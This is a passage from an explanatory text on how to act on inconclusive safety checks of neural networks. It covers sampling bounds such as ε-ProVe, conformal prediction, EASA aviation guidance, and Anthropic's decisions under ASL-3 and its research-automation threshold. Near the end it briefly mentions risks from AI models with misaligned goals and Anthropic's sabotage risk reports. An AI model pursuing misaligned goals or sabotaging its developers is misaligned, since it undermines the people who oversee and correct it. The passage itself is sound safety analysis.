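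The fallback has to be safe from every state in which it might take over, including awkward ones the network has steered into. The system may also switch rapidly between the two controllers at the boundary, which separate proofs for each controller don't cover. Monitoring is simple when the input is five numbers, each with a fixed range. For camera images, engineers usually have to settle for detecting inputs that look unlike the training data, and this detection can be wrong. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers both runtime monitoring and this kind of detection for aviation.

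### What sampling can establish

If the network has to handle the open region without a fallback, sampling can at least limit how much of the region is unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, do this with a method called ε-ProVe. They first arrange the network's output so that a negative number means a violation. The method then works as follows:

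1. Draw n random points from the region and run the network on each.
2. If no output is negative, label the region safe. If every output is negative, label it unsafe.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and test each half with new points. Stop when the pieces reach a minimum size, and leave any that are still mixed out of the safe set.

The range of sampled outputs is an underapproximation because it contains only outputs that the network can produce and usually misses some. Unlike a relaxed verifier, ε-ProVe can therefore overlook a violation.

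The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose that less than a share R of the region is safe. A random point then passes with probability below R, and n independent points all pass with probability below Rⁿ. If all n do pass, the tester can state with confidence

α = 1 − Rⁿ

that at least a share R of the region is safe. To claim 99.9 per cent safe with 99.9 per cent confidence, n must satisfy 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.001, which gives n ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 = 6,904.3, or 6,905 points. For the claim to hold in m regions at once, the requirement becomes n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

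| Safe share R | Confidence α | Regions | Points per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.9% | 1 | 1,379 |
| 99.5% | 99.9% | 10,000 | 3,216 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 | 6,905 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 1 | 6.9 million |

Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 points per region and set m from the number of regions that the method returns. Strictly, m should be the number of regions tested, because every test is another chance for a bad region to pass. But they used more points than they needed, so even with 10,000 tests, the total chance of a bad region passing is below 0.03 per cent.

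On one ACAS Xu network that violates its specification, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe regions covering 97.47 per cent of the input set. Each region may contain up to 0.5 per cent violations, so the guaranteed safe share is 97.0 per cent. Running the network on a million random points gave an estimated safe share of 99.25 per cent in 0.6 seconds. Sampling is therefore faster and more accurate if the developer wants only the safe share. ε-ProVe also shows where the safe regions are, which a developer needs to know to restrict operation or add a fallback.

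A region that is 99.9 per cent safe by volume can still contain a large block of violations, and an attacker needs only one point in it. In ACAS Xu's five dimensions, a box a quarter as wide as the region in every direction takes up 0.25⁵, or 0.098 per cent, of its volume. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, one for each pixel, a box 99 per cent as wide as the region in every direction takes up less than 0.04 per cent.

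Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 regions that their method had labelled safe for a small network with two inputs, and found violations in two of them. The violations covered 0.031 per cent of one region and 0.0488 per cent of the other, far below the permitted 0.5 per cent (the paper's supplement gives this limit as 0.05 per cent, which must be a slip). A sample of 3,500 random points has a 34 per cent chance of missing the first region's violations and an 18 per cent chance of missing the second's. The method therefore worked as designed, but a sound verifier would not have labelled either region safe.

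For small networks, drawing more points is easy. At the speed of the plain sampling test, 6.9 billion points would take a little over an hour and, if none were unsafe, would bound the unsafe share at about one in a billion. Real inputs aren't spread evenly over the region as the sampled points are, which is a harder problem. A controller also influences its own later inputs, so it may keep steering towards the same small unsafe patch.

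Conformal prediction, which NNV offers for larger networks, can use realistic inputs instead. In the simplest version, a tester runs the network on k calibration inputs, scores each output by how close it comes to a violation, and takes the highest score as a limit. If the next input comes from the same source, each of the k + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score therefore exceeds the limit with probability at most 1/(k + 1), which is one in 1,000 for 999 calibration inputs.

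This needs far fewer points than the 6,905 above because its guarantee is weaker. The one in 1,000 is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For a single set of 999 inputs, the chance that the limit covers at least 99.9 per cent of new inputs is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 63 per cent. Neither calculation applies to inputs from a different source, such as an ageing sensor or an attacker.

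The word "confidence" does not always refer to a guarantee of this kind. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the "unknown dilemma" of inconclusive relaxed checks by repeatedly building sets of outputs that the network can actually produce. Any violation found in these sets is genuine. If neither the sets nor random samples reveal a violation, the tool reports that the specification holds with a "confidence level", defined as the share of sampled outputs that lie inside the convex hull of the sets. Even a level of 100 per cent puts no limit on the share of unsafe inputs. The number of samples would be more informative, because the formula for α turns it into such a limit.

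### What aviation guidance asks for

Someone who accepts the remaining risk should record enough for another person to reopen the question, because a later verifier may settle it. The record should include the exact network and specification, the verifier's version and time limit, the best bound it reached, the regions still undecided, the attacks that failed and the number of samples. For an aircraft system, a regulator will also want to see this evidence.

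In Europe that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, lists objectives for developers seeking approval. One is to verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, across all the conditions it is designed for. Another is to verify that it is robust in adverse conditions, with test cases that include unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. The paper calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

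Neither objective requires a proof or specifies how to handle an "unknown". An undecided query is therefore not an automatic failure, but the developer still has to argue for robustness using other evidence. EASA is stricter about converting the trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft. It expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary to show that the conversion has preserved the model's properties. This is sensible because rounding errors can invalidate a proof.

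*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, published by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in April 2023, is more optimistic about proofs. It applied formal methods, supported by statistical ones, to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. It found that these methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The network's output is used only for maintenance on the ground, so a mistake would be less urgent than one in flight. The report recommends no particular tool and concludes that the methods need to scale better.

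Newer guidance is still in draft. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods to use to meet such objectives. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has started from individual applications instead of general guidance, so a developer there would probably have to negotiate case by case how to treat an undecided result.

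A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September comes closest to a rule for such cases. EASA asks for assurance in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests asking developers, among other things, where the boundaries of the intended operating conditions lie, what the system should not be used for, and how override and performance monitoring will work. These questions fit restricting the system's use or providing a fallback better than only recording the risk as accepted.

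The same paper distinguishes between tools whose output someone independently checks, which may need no formal qualification, and tools whose output people rely on without checking. It discusses AI-based tools, but the reasoning also applies to verifiers, because people mostly accept a "holds" result without checking it. A developer who uses a verifier's partial proofs to define where a network may operate relies heavily on the verifier and should expect questions about its soundness.

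### Capabilities that a developer could not rule out

Developers of the most capable AI models also have to act on inconclusive safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy then requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

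In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It did so because it "could not rule out the need" for them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

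These results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model this way, whether or not it had established the need by then. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them early.

If the precaution was unnecessary, its drawbacks were moderate. The classifiers add computing costs and block some legitimate work, although Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic and planned exemptions for vetted organisations. If the company had wrongly gone without the protections, the model might have helped someone build a weapon that could kill a great many people. Anthropic could also reverse the precaution. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy allows a higher standard than the company is sure it needs, and that the company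 may remove the protections if further tests show that the model doesn't need them. Here B/V is tiny, so even a small probability of danger justifies the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. However, it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must write a case that identifies the risks from misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

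Anthropic was in doubt about both thresholds. It applied the full set of protections for the weapons threshold, but for the research threshold it answered "no" and still completed much of the paperwork that a "yes" would have required. The reports reduce the harm if the "no" is wrong. But the company has a commercial interest in the answer, and a rule that depends on whether it can "confidently" rule something out gives it a lot of discretion.

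These decisions resemble a response to an undecided proof in some ways. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it lacked evidence of safety, without waiting for evidence of danger. Inconclusive results also become more common near the limit. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds, much as the worked network needs one pass to prove y ≤ 0.8 but a split to prove y ≤ 0.6. If a company can never rule a capability out, the threshold is no use for telling models apart, just as a verifier that always returns "unknown" is no use for telling networks apart.

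A sound proof of safety can be wrong only because of software bugs or rounding, but a capability evaluation that finds no danger may have missed it. The evaluation covers only the tasks the testers thought of and the prompts they tried, and a more skilled user may get more out of the model. Testers also cannot ethically run the decisive experiment of letting novices try to build a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections, and that conclusion could be wrong for these reasons.
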